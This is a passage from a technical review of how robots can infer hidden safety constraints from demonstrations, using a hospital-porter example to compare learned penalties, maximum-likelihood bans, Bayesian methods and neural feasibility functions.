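| Gaussian, subtracting 0.0005w² | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| Jeffreys | 9.7 | 14.3 |

All the finite estimates are above 6, so they all reproduce the porters' route in the first building. None is close to 56, the value the penalty must exceed for the robot to take the detour in the second building. With a penalty of 13.3, the robot scores the ward route there at −17.3 and the detour at −60, so it drives through the ward. The fitted model also predicts, with near certainty, that the porters would do the same. Collecting more records from the first building would not fix this in any realistic time, because the estimate grows only with the logarithm of N. Under the stronger Gaussian prior, passing 56 would take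 about 3 × 10²² trips.

A learner could keep the whole probability distribution over w instead of a single estimate, which would at least show its uncertainty. However, the likelihood is almost flat once w is well above 6, so in that range the distribution has the shape of the prior. With the stronger Gaussian prior, the probability that w exceeds 56 is effectively zero. With a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails, and a scale of 2.5 minutes, it is about 17% after 20 trips and 25% after 2,000. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) proves, however, that with a Cauchy prior the average weight does not exist under complete separation. Whether the robot treats a ban as a serious possibility therefore depends on the prior, which someone chose before looking at any trips.

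Demonstrations from the second building are far more informative. With the stronger Gaussian prior, 12 trips along the 60-minute detour raise the estimate above 56, however many records there are from the first building. Work on transferable rewards takes advantage of this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier results that a learned reward carries over to new environments if the demonstrations come from environments that behave differently enough. Its method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then chooses the ones that will reduce its uncertainty most. The method has guarantees for any new environment and needs significantly fewer demonstrations. But the guarantees apply to an expert who has a reward to recover. For porters with a strict rule,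 each new building only raises the lowest penalty that fits, and the estimate would again be too low for a third building with a three-hour detour.

### A penalty that learns as well as a constraint

Despite these problems, including the rule in the reward is attractive because it is simple. Methods that learn a constraint separately usually solve three nested problems, searching for a cost function c, a multiplier λ that weights the cost, and the best policy given both. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the multiplier is redundant if the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each member, because the learner can then search for λc directly. The problem then reduces to ordinary IRL, where the reward is a known task reward minus a learned cost.

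Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah", most of which had to stay out of part of the track. They trained each version for 5 million steps with five random seeds, and measured the share of episodes with any violation and the reward collected before the first violation. They compared the results with those of an established method that learns the constraint and the multiplier separately. Plain IRL had a significantly lower violation rate on three of four summary statistics, and its reward was generally higher, though not always significantly. A version with three modifications earned significantly more reward on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three.

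The improved version also kept violations near zero when 20%, 50% or 80% of the half-cheetah demonstrations broke the rule, as did the established method. An older IRL method earned no reward before its first violation in any of the three cases.

These results make a good case for the simpler method within one environment, but the comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies. When Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild the established method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly. They also report that results varied a lot between runs. In the simpler method's favor, they tuned only one setting, the learning rate of the learned term, while the established method relies on many settings specific to each environment.

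The weight doesn't settle here either. In the plain version, Hugessen and colleagues clip the learned cost to a range from 0 to 20, which technically breaks the assumption behind their proof. In the improved version, they remove the upper limit and pull the cost towards zero only in situations that the expert visited. Elsewhere the cost can keep growing, limited mainly by a penalty on large network weights and by the end of training. The size of the cost in forbidden situations therefore comes largely from these settings, just as the hospital's 13.3 comes from the prior. This does no harm within the training environment, because any sufficiently large cost keeps the agent out.

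### What happens when the task changes

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes up the question those experiments left open. It compares a learner that adds a correction to the known reward, as Hugessen and colleagues do, with one that learns a separate cost and then plans under a constraint.

The upper limit on the number of samples needed for training is lower for the correction than for the constraint learner by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, leaving aside other constants. That factor is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The constraint learner's limit is higher because it also has to estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since a constraint must rule those out. The limits are guarantees, and the methods may need fewer samples in practice,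 but the correction also converged faster in the experiments.

The correction can fail in a different environment. In a worked example by Yue and colleagues, an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 walks up a grid two squares wide to a goal worth 10, and a forbidden square lies on the shortest path. A correction of −3 on that square makes stepping onto it worth 1.9 and walking round it worth about 2.4, so the agent walks round. With the same correction, when the goal's reward rises to 20 and some moves become unreliable, stepping onto the square is worth 6.8 and walking round it about 4.0, so the agent breaks the rule.

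The correction would fail even without the unreliable moves. Walking round would then be worth 4.8, which is still too little, and the correction stops working once the goal is worth slightly more than 12. The smallest correction that works in the original task is about −2.5, and Yue and colleagues chose one close to that. A correction of −30 would also have fitted the expert's behaviour, and would have worked until the goal was worth about 120. A correction can therefore fit perfectly and still fail after a modest change, and how much change it can withstand depends on the size the learner happened to pick.

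Yue and colleagues tested learned corrections and separately learned costs on four 7-by-7 grids. They trained both learners with a goal worth 1 and random moves 5% of the time, then transferred what each had learned to versions with random moves 10% of the time and goals worth 2, 7, 7 and 15. The corrections led to policies that entered forbidden squares, whereas with the learned costs, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's. A further test on the first grid, this time with a small positive budget, changed only the goal's value. The correction remained safe at 1.4 and failed at 1.6, while the learned cost remained safe up to 2, the highest value tested.

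They saw the same pattern with the half-cheetah after increasing its rewards by 10% and adding noise to its observations. With the correction, it learned to avoid violations sooner in the original task but still committed them in the altered one, where the separate cost did better. These experiments are small, with three random seeds each, but the failure is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

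Hugessen and colleagues, however, propose using the learned function as a constraint in the new task and letting the planning algorithm find a new multiplier, rather than carrying the correction over as a fixed penalty. They say a designer can do this because the learned function equals the one a constraint learner would find, up to a constant multiple. Yue and colleagues' transfer tests add the correction to the new reward unchanged, so they do not test this proposal. In the hospital, the function learned from 2,000 trips is 13.3 times the number of ward entries. An algorithm required to keep that function at zero in the second building would increase the multiplier until it exceeded about 4.2, when the penalty passes 56 and the robot takes the detour.

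Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that in deep learning generally, a penalty coefficient rarely suits a new task, because its effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the objective. A limit such as "no ward entries" keeps its meaning. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed coefficients they tried met that target, but a method that adjusted the coefficient during training met it across a wide range of settings.

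The fitted weight therefore does not transfer, but the learned cost function it multiplies may. Using that function as a constraint still requires a limit on the cost. A neural network will seldom assign exactly zero cost to permitted ground, and under a limit of zero, even a tiny positive cost would close a corridor that the porters use every day. Someone therefore has to decide how small a cost to ignore.

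A positive limit brings a different risk: the learned cost can be high enough to explain the expert's behavior but too low to rule out the same move in a new environment. Yue and colleagues describe a square with a true cost of 1 and a limit, after adjusting for discounting, of 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to explain why the expert stays away. Suppose the move onto the square succeeds only 90% of the time in a new environment. The true expected cost is then 0.9, still over the limit, but the learned one is 0.765, which is under it, so the agent takes the forbidden path.

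## Finding the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely

A fitted penalty never converges because a larger one always fits the porters' records slightly better. A ban is the limit of those penalties. It sets the probability of a ward trip to exactly zero, so it fits the records better than any finite penalty, and it has no size for a learner to underestimate. Scobee and Sastry therefore keep the reward fixed and search for the bans that make the demonstrations most probable. An earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay could narrow down the possible constraints but did not settle how to rank them.

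### The starting model and the candidate bans

The search starts from a nominal model, which is either generic or a baseline. A generic model is broad. For cars, it might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², with a simple reward such as minimising travel time. The inferred constraints then narrow it down to one car on one road. A baseline model describes the same system at an earlier time, when it was well understood, and the inferred constraints represent what has changed since. A hospital could build a baseline by recording its porters' trips before the ward became an isolation ward, estimating their reward from those trips with ordinary IRL, and then inferring new bans from later trips.

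There are three kinds of candidate constraints. State constraints ban a place, action constraints ban a move wherever it occurs, and feature constraints ban everything with a certain property, such as being inside an isolation ward. Scobee and Sastry give every state and every action its own yes-or-no feature, so that each candidate is a ban on one feature and can be compared directly with the others. They call these bans minimal constraints and combine them to build larger constraint sets.

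In the hospital, "never enter this ward", "never turn in at a ward door" and "never enter an isolation ward" exclude the same trips. The demonstrations are therefore equally probable under all three, and once the search has accepted one, adding the others changes nothing. The choice matters in the second building, where a ban on the first ward is no help. Feature constraints do carry over to new regions with the same features, which Scobee (2020) considers an advantage in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but the porters' trips in the first building give no reason to prefer a constraint on a feature to a ban on one particular ward.

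A ban on the ward also removes the turn at the ward door, and removing one move can require removing others. If a one-way airlock leads only into the ward, the learner also removes the move into the airlock. It then checks whether that has left another place without an exit, and repeats the check until there are no more moves to remove.

### From likelihood to probability mass

Scobee and Sastry treat all the constraint sets under consideration as equally plausible beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the most probable set given the demonstrations is then the one under which the demonstrations are most probable. For N independent demonstrations with rewards R₁ to R_N, the maximum-entropy model gives

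P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R₁ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N

if all of them obey the constraint set C, and zero if any of them breaks it. Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over every trajectory that C permits.

The numerator doesn't depend on C, because the reward and the demonstrations are fixed. The best constraint set is therefore the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without excluding a demonstration. Let m be the total probability, under the nominal model, of the trajectories that C excludes. Removing them multiplies Z by 1 − m, so the probability of the demonstrations rises by a factor of

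1 / (1 − m)^N

This factor grows with m, so the most likely constraint is the one that forbids behavior with the greatest total probability under the nominal model without forbidding any of the demonstrations.

Suppose now that every recorded porter went round the building, and none crossed the courtyard. In the nominal model, with one unit of reward per minute, the ward route has 99.7% of the probability. Banning it makes each recorded trip about 356 times as probable, and 20 such trips about 10⁵¹ times as probable. Banning the courtyard removes only 0.03% of the probability, so it makes almost no difference. Banning a broom cupboard that no sensible route passes through would have an even smaller effect.

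### Why an unrestricted search forbids everything unseen

A ban that excludes no demonstration reduces Z or leaves it unchanged, so adding one never makes the demonstrations less probable. If the search may forbid any set of state-action pairs, it can maximize their probability by forbidding every pair that does not appear in the records. In the hospital, that would rule out the courtyard, the canteen and every corridor that the recorded porters had no reason to use.

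A noisy demonstrator has some chance of visiting every reachable state, so forbidding any reachable state that the expert did not visit always makes the demonstrations more likely. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that such a constraint is likely to generalise poorly to a new reward, because it forbids safe actions that the expert happened not to take as well as unsafe ones. For example, a robot that learned such a constraint from deliveries to the operating theatres could not deliver to the canteen.

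The learner can infer too many constraints partly because it treats all constraint sets as equally plausible, whether they contain one ban or 50. Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to limit the number. An expert can supply a short library of plausible constraints. The learner can subtract a penalty for each minimal constraint in the set, but then it may have to compare an enormous number of combinations. Their main experiment has 81 places, eight moves and two coloured features, which give 91 minimal constraints and about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible sets. The third way, which they chose, is to add minimal constraints one at a time and stop when the improvement becomes small.

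### Counting each trajectory once

To choose the next ban, the learner needs the share of expected trajectories that touch each feature at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm instead computes the average number of times a trajectory touches each feature. Suppose 30% of expected trips pass a nurses' station and two thirds of those pass it again on the way back. The average is 0.5 visits per trip, but a ban on the station would exclude only 30% of trips.

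Scobee and Sastry modify the forward pass of that algorithm, which moves probability across the map one time step at a time. For each place s and time t, they store the probability D that a trip is there, and for each feature, the probability Φ that a trip is there and has already touched the feature. When an action touches the feature, only the difference

D − Φ

counts as new. Both quantities then move on to the next places, in proportion to how often the demonstrator would take each action and where that action leads. At the final time, adding Φ over all places gives the share of trips that have touched the feature at least once. On the second visit to the nurses' station, D and Φ are both 0.2, so the difference is zero and the share stays at 30%.

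A single pass gives the shares for all the candidate bans, so the learner does not have to solve the task again for each one. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) reports that this takes on the order of S²(S + A) operations for S states and A actions. That is about 600,000 for a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, which is trivial, but about 10¹⁸ for a map with a million states. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood and adapts the approach to tasks too large to tabulate.

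### The greedy search and its guarantee

In each round, the learner discards any candidate constraint that a demonstration violates. It adds the remaining candidate whose excluded trajectories have the highest total probability, then recalculates the totals with the new constraint in force. This is a greedy solution to the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to pick a fixed number of sets that together cover as much as possible. Each constraint covers the trajectories it excludes, weighted by their probability under the nominal model. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

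The greedy choice cannot fall too far behind. Let M be the mass that the best set of i bans covers, and G the mass that the greedy search has covered so far. Between them, the i best bans cover at least M − G of what is still uncovered, so at least one of them covers a further (M − G)/i. The greedy search picks a ban that does at least as well, so each round closes at least 1/i of the remaining gap. After i rounds, the search has covered at least

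[1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i] × M

The fraction in brackets is 1 for a single ban, 75% for two and 67% for six, and it never falls below 63%.

The greedy search can still choose the wrong bans. Suppose a hospital has two forbidden wards, each on 40% of expected trips, and a service lift that goes only to those wards. If 22% of expected trips use the lift to reach the first ward and another 22% use it to reach the second, the lift is on 44% of trips, more than either ward. The search therefore bans the lift first, although no rule forbids it. Its first two bans cover 62% of expected trips, while banning the two wards would cover 80%. If the search continues, it adds both wards but never removes the lift. The extra ban makes no difference while the lift serves only the forbidden wards, but it would block permitted trips if the lift began to serve a permitted floor.

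Bans that meet the guarantee can also fit the demonstrations much worse than the percentages suggest. In the three-route example, the best two bans remove all the mass except the 0.25% on the route round the building, which the porters actually take. A pair that removed only the guaranteed 75% as much mass would leave that route with a predicted share of about 1%. The greedy search does far better in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

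### When to stop

The search needs a stopping rule because another ban nearly always makes the demonstrations slightly more likely. Scobee and Sastry base theirs on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the observed frequencies. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's observed frequency to its predicted probability, averaged over the demonstrations, and it is zero when the predictions match the frequencies perfectly. The search stops when the best remaining ban would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold, and it leaves that ban out.

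When every porter goes round the building, the observed frequency of that route is 1, so the divergence is the negative logarithm of the route's predicted probability.

| Bans in force | Ward | Round the building | Courtyard | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.03% | 6.00 |
| Ward | 0 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.13 |
| Ward and courtyard | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The ban on the ward reduces the divergence by 5.88, so the search accepts it at any reasonable threshold. Adding a ban on the courtyard reduces it by another 0.127. With a threshold of 0.1, the value that Scobee and Sastry settled on, the search accepts that ban too, although the hospital has no rule against crossing the courtyard. If the courtyard took 13 minutes instead of 12, the second reduction would be 0.049, and the search would stop before adding the courtyard ban.

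Before the ban on the ward, banning the courtyard would have gained only 0.0003. It gains more afterwards because the ward's probability moves to the remaining routes, and the courtyard is one of only two left. Each correct ban can therefore increase the gain from banning alternatives that are actually permitted.

A ban that excludes no demonstration reduces the divergence by −log(1 − m), where m is now the share of the probability that the ban removes from the current model. A threshold of 0.1 therefore accepts such a ban exactly when m is above 9.5%, regardless of what the demonstrations otherwise look like. The courtyard's share falls to that level when crossing it takes about 12.25 minutes, so a delay of 15 seconds determines whether the robot treats it as forbidden.

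Scobee and Sastry chose the divergence because, unlike the probability of the whole set of demonstrations, it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so a long record does not make every tiny improvement look important. However, that number matters for judging whether the porters avoided the courtyard by chance. With only the ward banned, the model's probability that nobody crosses the courtyard is 53% for five trips, 8% for 20, and about three in a million for 100. Chance is enough to explain the avoidance over five trips, but over 100, something must be keeping the porters out, though it need not be a rule. The search adds the ban in all three cases, but would not do so if the record contained a single crossing.

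The shares also depend on how finely the map is drawn. If the 13-minute courtyard contains three almost identical paths, the model treats them as three separate options, and the gain from banning the courtyard rises from 0.049 to 0.139, above the threshold. People don't seem to choose this way. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a path round an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there and equally short. The exponential model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did.

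Bobu and colleagues propose a model that reduces the weight of each path according to how many similar paths surround it. The model predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from what people did. The second group had only 37 people, so the test could not have detected a small error. The results still show that the usual model can put too much probability on areas with many similar paths. A constraint learner that relies on the usual model would then infer too readily that an area nobody entered was forbidden.

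### Recovering known constraints on a grid

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on simulated trips across a 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and tries to reach the bottom-right corner by the shortest path, moving one square at a time in any of eight directions. Some squares have a green or blue feature. In the main run, they drew 100 demonstrations from a model with known constraints, gave the learner the same grid without those constraints, and set the threshold at 0.1.

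The search first banned a feature, then a move, then individual squares. According to Scobee, all six of its selections were real constraints. The search missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is unsurprising, and banning it would remove almost no probability.

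They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent draws for each combination. The false-positive rate (the share of selected constraints that were not real) was higher with lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned model matched the demonstrations closely but contained many false constraints. With enough demonstrations, a threshold of 0.1 kept false positives low and still produced a good match.

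Both trends follow from the acceptance rule. Suppose the learner has already found the real constraints and the model of the demonstrator is correct. It can then wrongly accept a candidate only if the candidate's share m is above the level set by the threshold d and none of the N demonstrations touches the candidate. The probability that none does is (1 − m)^N, which is less than exp(−dN). At a threshold of 0.1, this limit is 37% for ten demonstrations and 0.005% for 100. At a threshold of 0.01, it is 37% even for 100 demonstrations, so a lower threshold needs proportionally more demonstrations to keep the same limit. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so on a map with thousands of candidates, a few errors are likely unless the limit is very small.

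*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) later used the same grid to compare Scobee and Sastry's best results with a method that learns penalties and converts them to probabilities that something is forbidden. When a probability of at least 0.6 counted as a ban, the new method matched the demonstrations about as well and did as well or better on false positives. At a stricter cut-off of 0.7, it produced fewer false positives but matched the demonstrations less well because it missed too many constraints. The trade-off between false positives and fit therefore also occurs when the search is not greedy.

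Neither comparison counts the constraints that the learner missed. Glazier and colleagues defend this by arguing that demonstrations may carry no information about forbidden squares in a far corner that no reasonable path goes near. This is a fair defense of the algorithm, but a low false-positive rate does not make the learned set safe for another task. On a trip from the bottom-right corner to the top-left, the most useful move on the grid would be the forbidden diagonal that the learner missed, and an agent with the six learned constraints would take it.

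### Sixteen people and an obstacle

In the second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor, and Scobee and Sastry converted their paths into moves on a grid of one-foot squares. They had already estimated a reward from people making the same walk without the obstacle. This gave them a baseline model, and the learner had to recover the constraint that the obstacle added. It considered only bans on squares, again with a threshold of 0.1.

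The learner correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every square the obstacle covered, but the squares it marked were enough to make the others unlikely to be visited. Finding the rest would have required a lower threshold, which risked marking more squares outside the obstacle. The learner had already marked three such squares.

The three false squares reflected a pattern in how the volunteers walked. Scobee compared the predictions under the learned constraints with those under the true obstacle, and the learned constraints matched the volunteers better. They moved more of the expected paths to the left of the obstacle, where people tended to walk. The true constraints were therefore not the ones that made the demonstrations most likely. Scobee concludes that the algorithm worked as intended, and that some influence missing from the model may have affected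 how people moved. But a user who did not already know where the obstacle was could not have told the three false squares from the real ones.

The same thing could easily happen in the hospital. Suppose the porters dislike the rain and treat the 12-minute courtyard as if it took 17 minutes. They would cross it on about one trip in 1,100, so 100 recorded trips would probably include no crossings. A learner whose reward counts only time would predict about 12 crossings, and would add a constraint against the courtyard to explain their absence. Fitting a weighted reward represents a rule as a finite dislike. This method can make the opposite mistake and treat a mild dislike as a rule. If the route around the building closed, the robot would then not cross the courtyard, even though the porters would.

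### What the learner has to know beforehand

Everything above depends on knowing the reward, including its scale. If the nominal model gave each minute half a unit of reward instead of one, banning the 12-minute courtyard would gain 0.31. At two units per minute, the gain would be 0.018 and the search would leave the courtyard open. Most later methods also take the reward as known because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Scobee likewise calls the problem of inferring both together ill-posed without further assumptions. Scobee and Sastry's best answer is a baseline model, because it at least replaces a guess about the reward with data. But the volunteers' leftward drift shows that a reward learned from earlier behaviour can still miss something.

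Like the maximum-entropy formula behind it, the derivation is exact only when each action's outcome is certain. When outcomes involve chance, Scobee and Sastry suggest a correction that treats the demonstrations as a selected sample. Suppose a lift sometimes opens into the ward, and the hospital keeps only the records of trips that stayed outside. The lift never opens into the ward in those records, so the learner removes that outcome and scales up the probabilities of the others. Scobee and Sastry point out that the adjusted probabilities describe the selected records, not the lift. A robot that used them to plan its own trips would plan as if the lift never opened into the ward.

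The strictest requirement is that no demonstration may break a proposed constraint. Suppose 999 trips go round the building and one porter, in an emergency, runs through the ward. Any ban on the ward gives that trip a probability of zero, so the learner has to reject the ban, however strongly the other 999 trips support it. The only other ban, on the courtyard, gains 0.0003 and falls below the threshold. The search therefore stops without finding any constraint, and the model still predicts that porters will go through the ward on 99.7% of their trips.

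## Constraint inference with chance, mistakes, mixed goals and large state spaces

The basic search can't find the ban if even one porter runs through the ward in an emergency. Unreliable lifts and differences in porters' preferences also cause problems, as does a robot's movement through continuous space, which has too many positions to list. Researchers have extended the likelihood method to handle these problems, mostly one at a time.

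### Unreliable lifts

Suppose the porters can use the stairs, which always take 10 minutes, or a lift, which takes 2 minutes half the time and 24 minutes the other half. The lift averages 13 minutes, so we would expect them to use the stairs. But the maximum-entropy formula multiplies the exponential of each trip's reward by the probability of its outcome, and the 2-minute trip's reward is so high that the model predicts the lift 99.9% of the time. This is equivalent to assuming that porters can choose a fast ride. If every recorded porter took the stairs, adding a lift ban to the model would reduce the divergence by 7.3, far above the usual threshold of 0.1.

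McPherson, Stocking and Sastry correct this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*. They use maximum causal entropy, in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far. Working backwards from the end of the trip, they calculate a value Q for each action a in each state s, and a value V for each state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V over the possible next states

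V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the permitted actions

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Because the first line averages over chance outcomes, the lift is worth −13 and the stairs −10, and the model predicts the lift on 4.7% of trips. Banning the lift would now gain only 0.05, so the search does not add that ban. To compare candidate bans, McPherson and colleagues calculate how far each would lower V at the start of the trip. The most likely ban is the one that lowers V most without excluding a demonstration.

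Chance also makes it hard to ban a place outright. If a lift opens into the ward on 2% of rides and the porters use it anyway, they cannot be following a rule that forbids any risk of being in the ward. McPherson and colleagues therefore put a limit, ψ, on the probability that any single action leads to a given place. A limit of 0 bans the place, and a limit of 1 leaves it unrestricted. Lowering the limit never makes the demonstrations less likely as long as it still permits them, so the learner sets it at the greatest risk the demonstrators took, here 2%, unless that would leave some place without a permitted action.

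This estimate depends on which risks the porters had reason to take. If they never needed a lift with a 3% risk, the learner will set the limit at 2% even if they would have accepted 3%. The limit also applies to each action separately, so a porter who takes 50 rides at 2% stays within it, even though the chance of ending up in the ward at least once is 64%.

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where 10% of moves slipped in a random wrong direction. The first five constraints it chose were real, and the first four made the demonstrations much more likely. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and the method missed real constraints outside that area. They fixed ψ at 25% for every square, so the experiment did not test whether the method can recover a demonstrator's tolerance for risk. Each move had a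 90% chance of reaching the intended square and only about a 1.4% chance of slipping into any particular wrong one, so in practice the rule was not to steer into a forbidden square.

### Emergencies and other violations

A limit on risk does not solve the problem of the emergency trip. The porter who ran through the ward chose an action that was almost certain to lead there, so the learner would have to raise ψ to nearly 1, and the constraint would then rule out almost nothing. Scobee and Sastry suggested that future methods should allow for constraints that demonstrators occasionally break.

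One way to allow for occasional violations is to give them a small probability instead of zero. Suppose a porter generally obeys the ban but breaks it on one trip in 1,000. The emergency trip then counts against the ban by a factor of about 1,000, while each of the other 999 trips counts in its favour by a factor of about 356. Overall, the records favour the ban by a factor with more than 2,500 digits.

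Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, also replace the single best set of constraints with a probability distribution over possible constraints. In the courtyard example, if 20 recorded porters all went round the building, the greedy search would ban the courtyard at a threshold of 0.1, but a Bayesian learner that initially gave a ban a 5% chance would raise that to only 40%. With that estimate, a cautious robot could avoid the courtyard on normal days but ask someone about it when the other route closed.

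The thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* lists further advantages of the Bayesian method. It can learn from incomplete trips, and even from isolated observations of what someone did in a particular place, and it works with imperfect demonstrators and random outcomes. Its main difficulty is the number of possible sets of banned places, which is about 10³⁰ for a map of 100 places. Splitting the map into four separate blocks of 25 places reduces this to about 34 million per block. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints within parts of the map and then combines them.

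Like the greedy search, a Bayesian learner can still mistake a dislike of rain for a ban on the courtyard if the assumed reward is wrong. More information about the trips, such as a ranking, can help with some mistakes. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from groups of demonstrations that someone has ranked. A hospital supervisor could put trips with no breach in the best group, those with brief entries to the ward in the next and those with long entries in the last. According to the thesis, this approach can distinguish constraints of different severity without computing a new policy at every step.

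### A neural network in place of a list

A robot with cameras and a dozen joints has too many possible states for a learner to consider banning each one. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the feasibility ζ(s, a) of each action in each state, on a scale from 0 for forbidden to 1 for permitted. The feasibility of a whole trip is the product of the values for its steps. To improve the fit, they adjust the network in the direction

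average of ∇log ζ(trip) over the demonstrations − average of ∇log ζ(trip) over the current policy's trips

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the network's settings. The first term raises feasibility where the demonstrators go, and the second lowers it where the current policy goes.

Training alternates between solving the delivery task and updating the constraint. The hospital robot starts with no constraint and learns to drive through the ward. Since the porters do not go there, the next update lowers the ward's feasibility. The robot then solves the task under the new constraint and goes round the building. Its trips now resemble the porters', so the two terms nearly cancel and the constraint stops changing. A broom cupboard that neither the porters nor the robot ever visits has no direct effect on either term, so its feasibility depends on how the network generalises from other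 places.

Solving the task after every update would be slow, so Malik and colleagues reuse trips from an earlier policy for several updates. They weight each step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old feasibility, and solve the task again when the old and new policies differ too much. They also add a term that pulls feasibility towards 1, to discourage unnecessary bans.

The method is meant to learn hard constraints but has to allow a small budget, because the network assigns some cost even to permitted trips. Multiplying the steps' feasibilities also makes long trips look risky. If each of 100 steps has a feasibility of 0.99, the whole trip has a feasibility of only 0.37. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) makes the related criticism that one unfamiliar step can push the estimated cost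 of a whole trip close to its maximum, which may make the agent too conservative.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a track where an agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a gold tile. An unconstrained agent stepped back and forth on one tile, while the expert drove laps. The learner recovered enough of a constraint to drive laps too. In two other tasks, it learned to keep a simulated half-cheetah and a simulated ant from moving too far backwards. It matched the expert on all three tasks, but so did an imitation method that the researchers had adapted to use the known reward.

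The methods differed when Malik and colleagues transferred the constraints learned on the ant to a simple point-shaped robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only agents using the constraint from Malik and colleagues' method performed as well as the experts. The constraints from the imitation method and a plain classifier prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that agents using them earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraints. For the point robot, Malik and colleagues had to retrain their constraint on the ant's position alone, because the two bodies had no other measurements in common. A designer therefore has to know which measurements a constraint could depend on before transferring it.

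The feasibility function also depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot represent a rule against entering an operating theatre after visiting the isolation ward unless the state records earlier visits.

Later work has addressed two weaknesses of the training method. Early in training, the policy may visit many safe places that the demonstrators also visit, and the update then pushes their feasibility both up and down. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a two-step alternative that first identifies states that are reliably infeasible and only then trains a classifier. The second weakness is the handling of uncertainty. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), in which the network outputs a distribution over feasibility. An average of 0.5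 can come from a distribution spread evenly between 0 and 1, which indicates high uncertainty, or from one concentrated near 0.5, which indicates much less.

### When the ban becomes a budget

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a cost function whose expected total must stay within a budget, rather than a set of forbidden states or actions. Their algorithm also alternates between optimizing a policy for the task and adjusting the constraint.

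The algorithm first finds the policy with the highest reward whose average cost is within a fixed budget β, and adds that policy to a collection. It then adjusts the cost function to make the lowest average cost in the collection as high as possible while keeping the expert's average cost within β. Repeating these steps eventually pushes the average cost of every policy that differs from the expert's above β. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches the expert's behaviour if only one policy earns the expert's reward. Their practical version instead raises the average cost of a mixture of the policies, which is easier to compute but has no such guarantee.

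Suppose porters use the ward on 1% of trips and the budget β is 0.01. The robot starts by using the ward on every trip. The learner can raise the cost of a ward trip to 1 before the porters' average cost reaches the budget, and the robot then uses the ward on 1% of trips, as the porters do. The cost is meaningful only relative to β, because a cost of 100 with a budget of 1 would give the same constraint. A cost of 1 does not mean that the ward is forbidden or certain to be unsafe.

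This budget also doesn't show why the porters entered the ward. Even if all their ward trips were emergencies, a robot rewarded only for saving time would use its allowance wherever it saved the most minutes. It might use it up carrying clean linen through the ward and have none left for a surgeon's emergency.

A positive budget causes a different problem if the porters never enter the ward. Their average constraint value is then zero however high the learner sets the value for a ward trip, although the network that Gaurav and colleagues use keeps that value between 0 and 1. If a ward trip counts as one step and β is 0.01, even a value of 1 lets the robot use the ward on 1% of trips. If the porters' ban is absolute, the designer would have to make the budget small enough that the remaining violations were acceptable.

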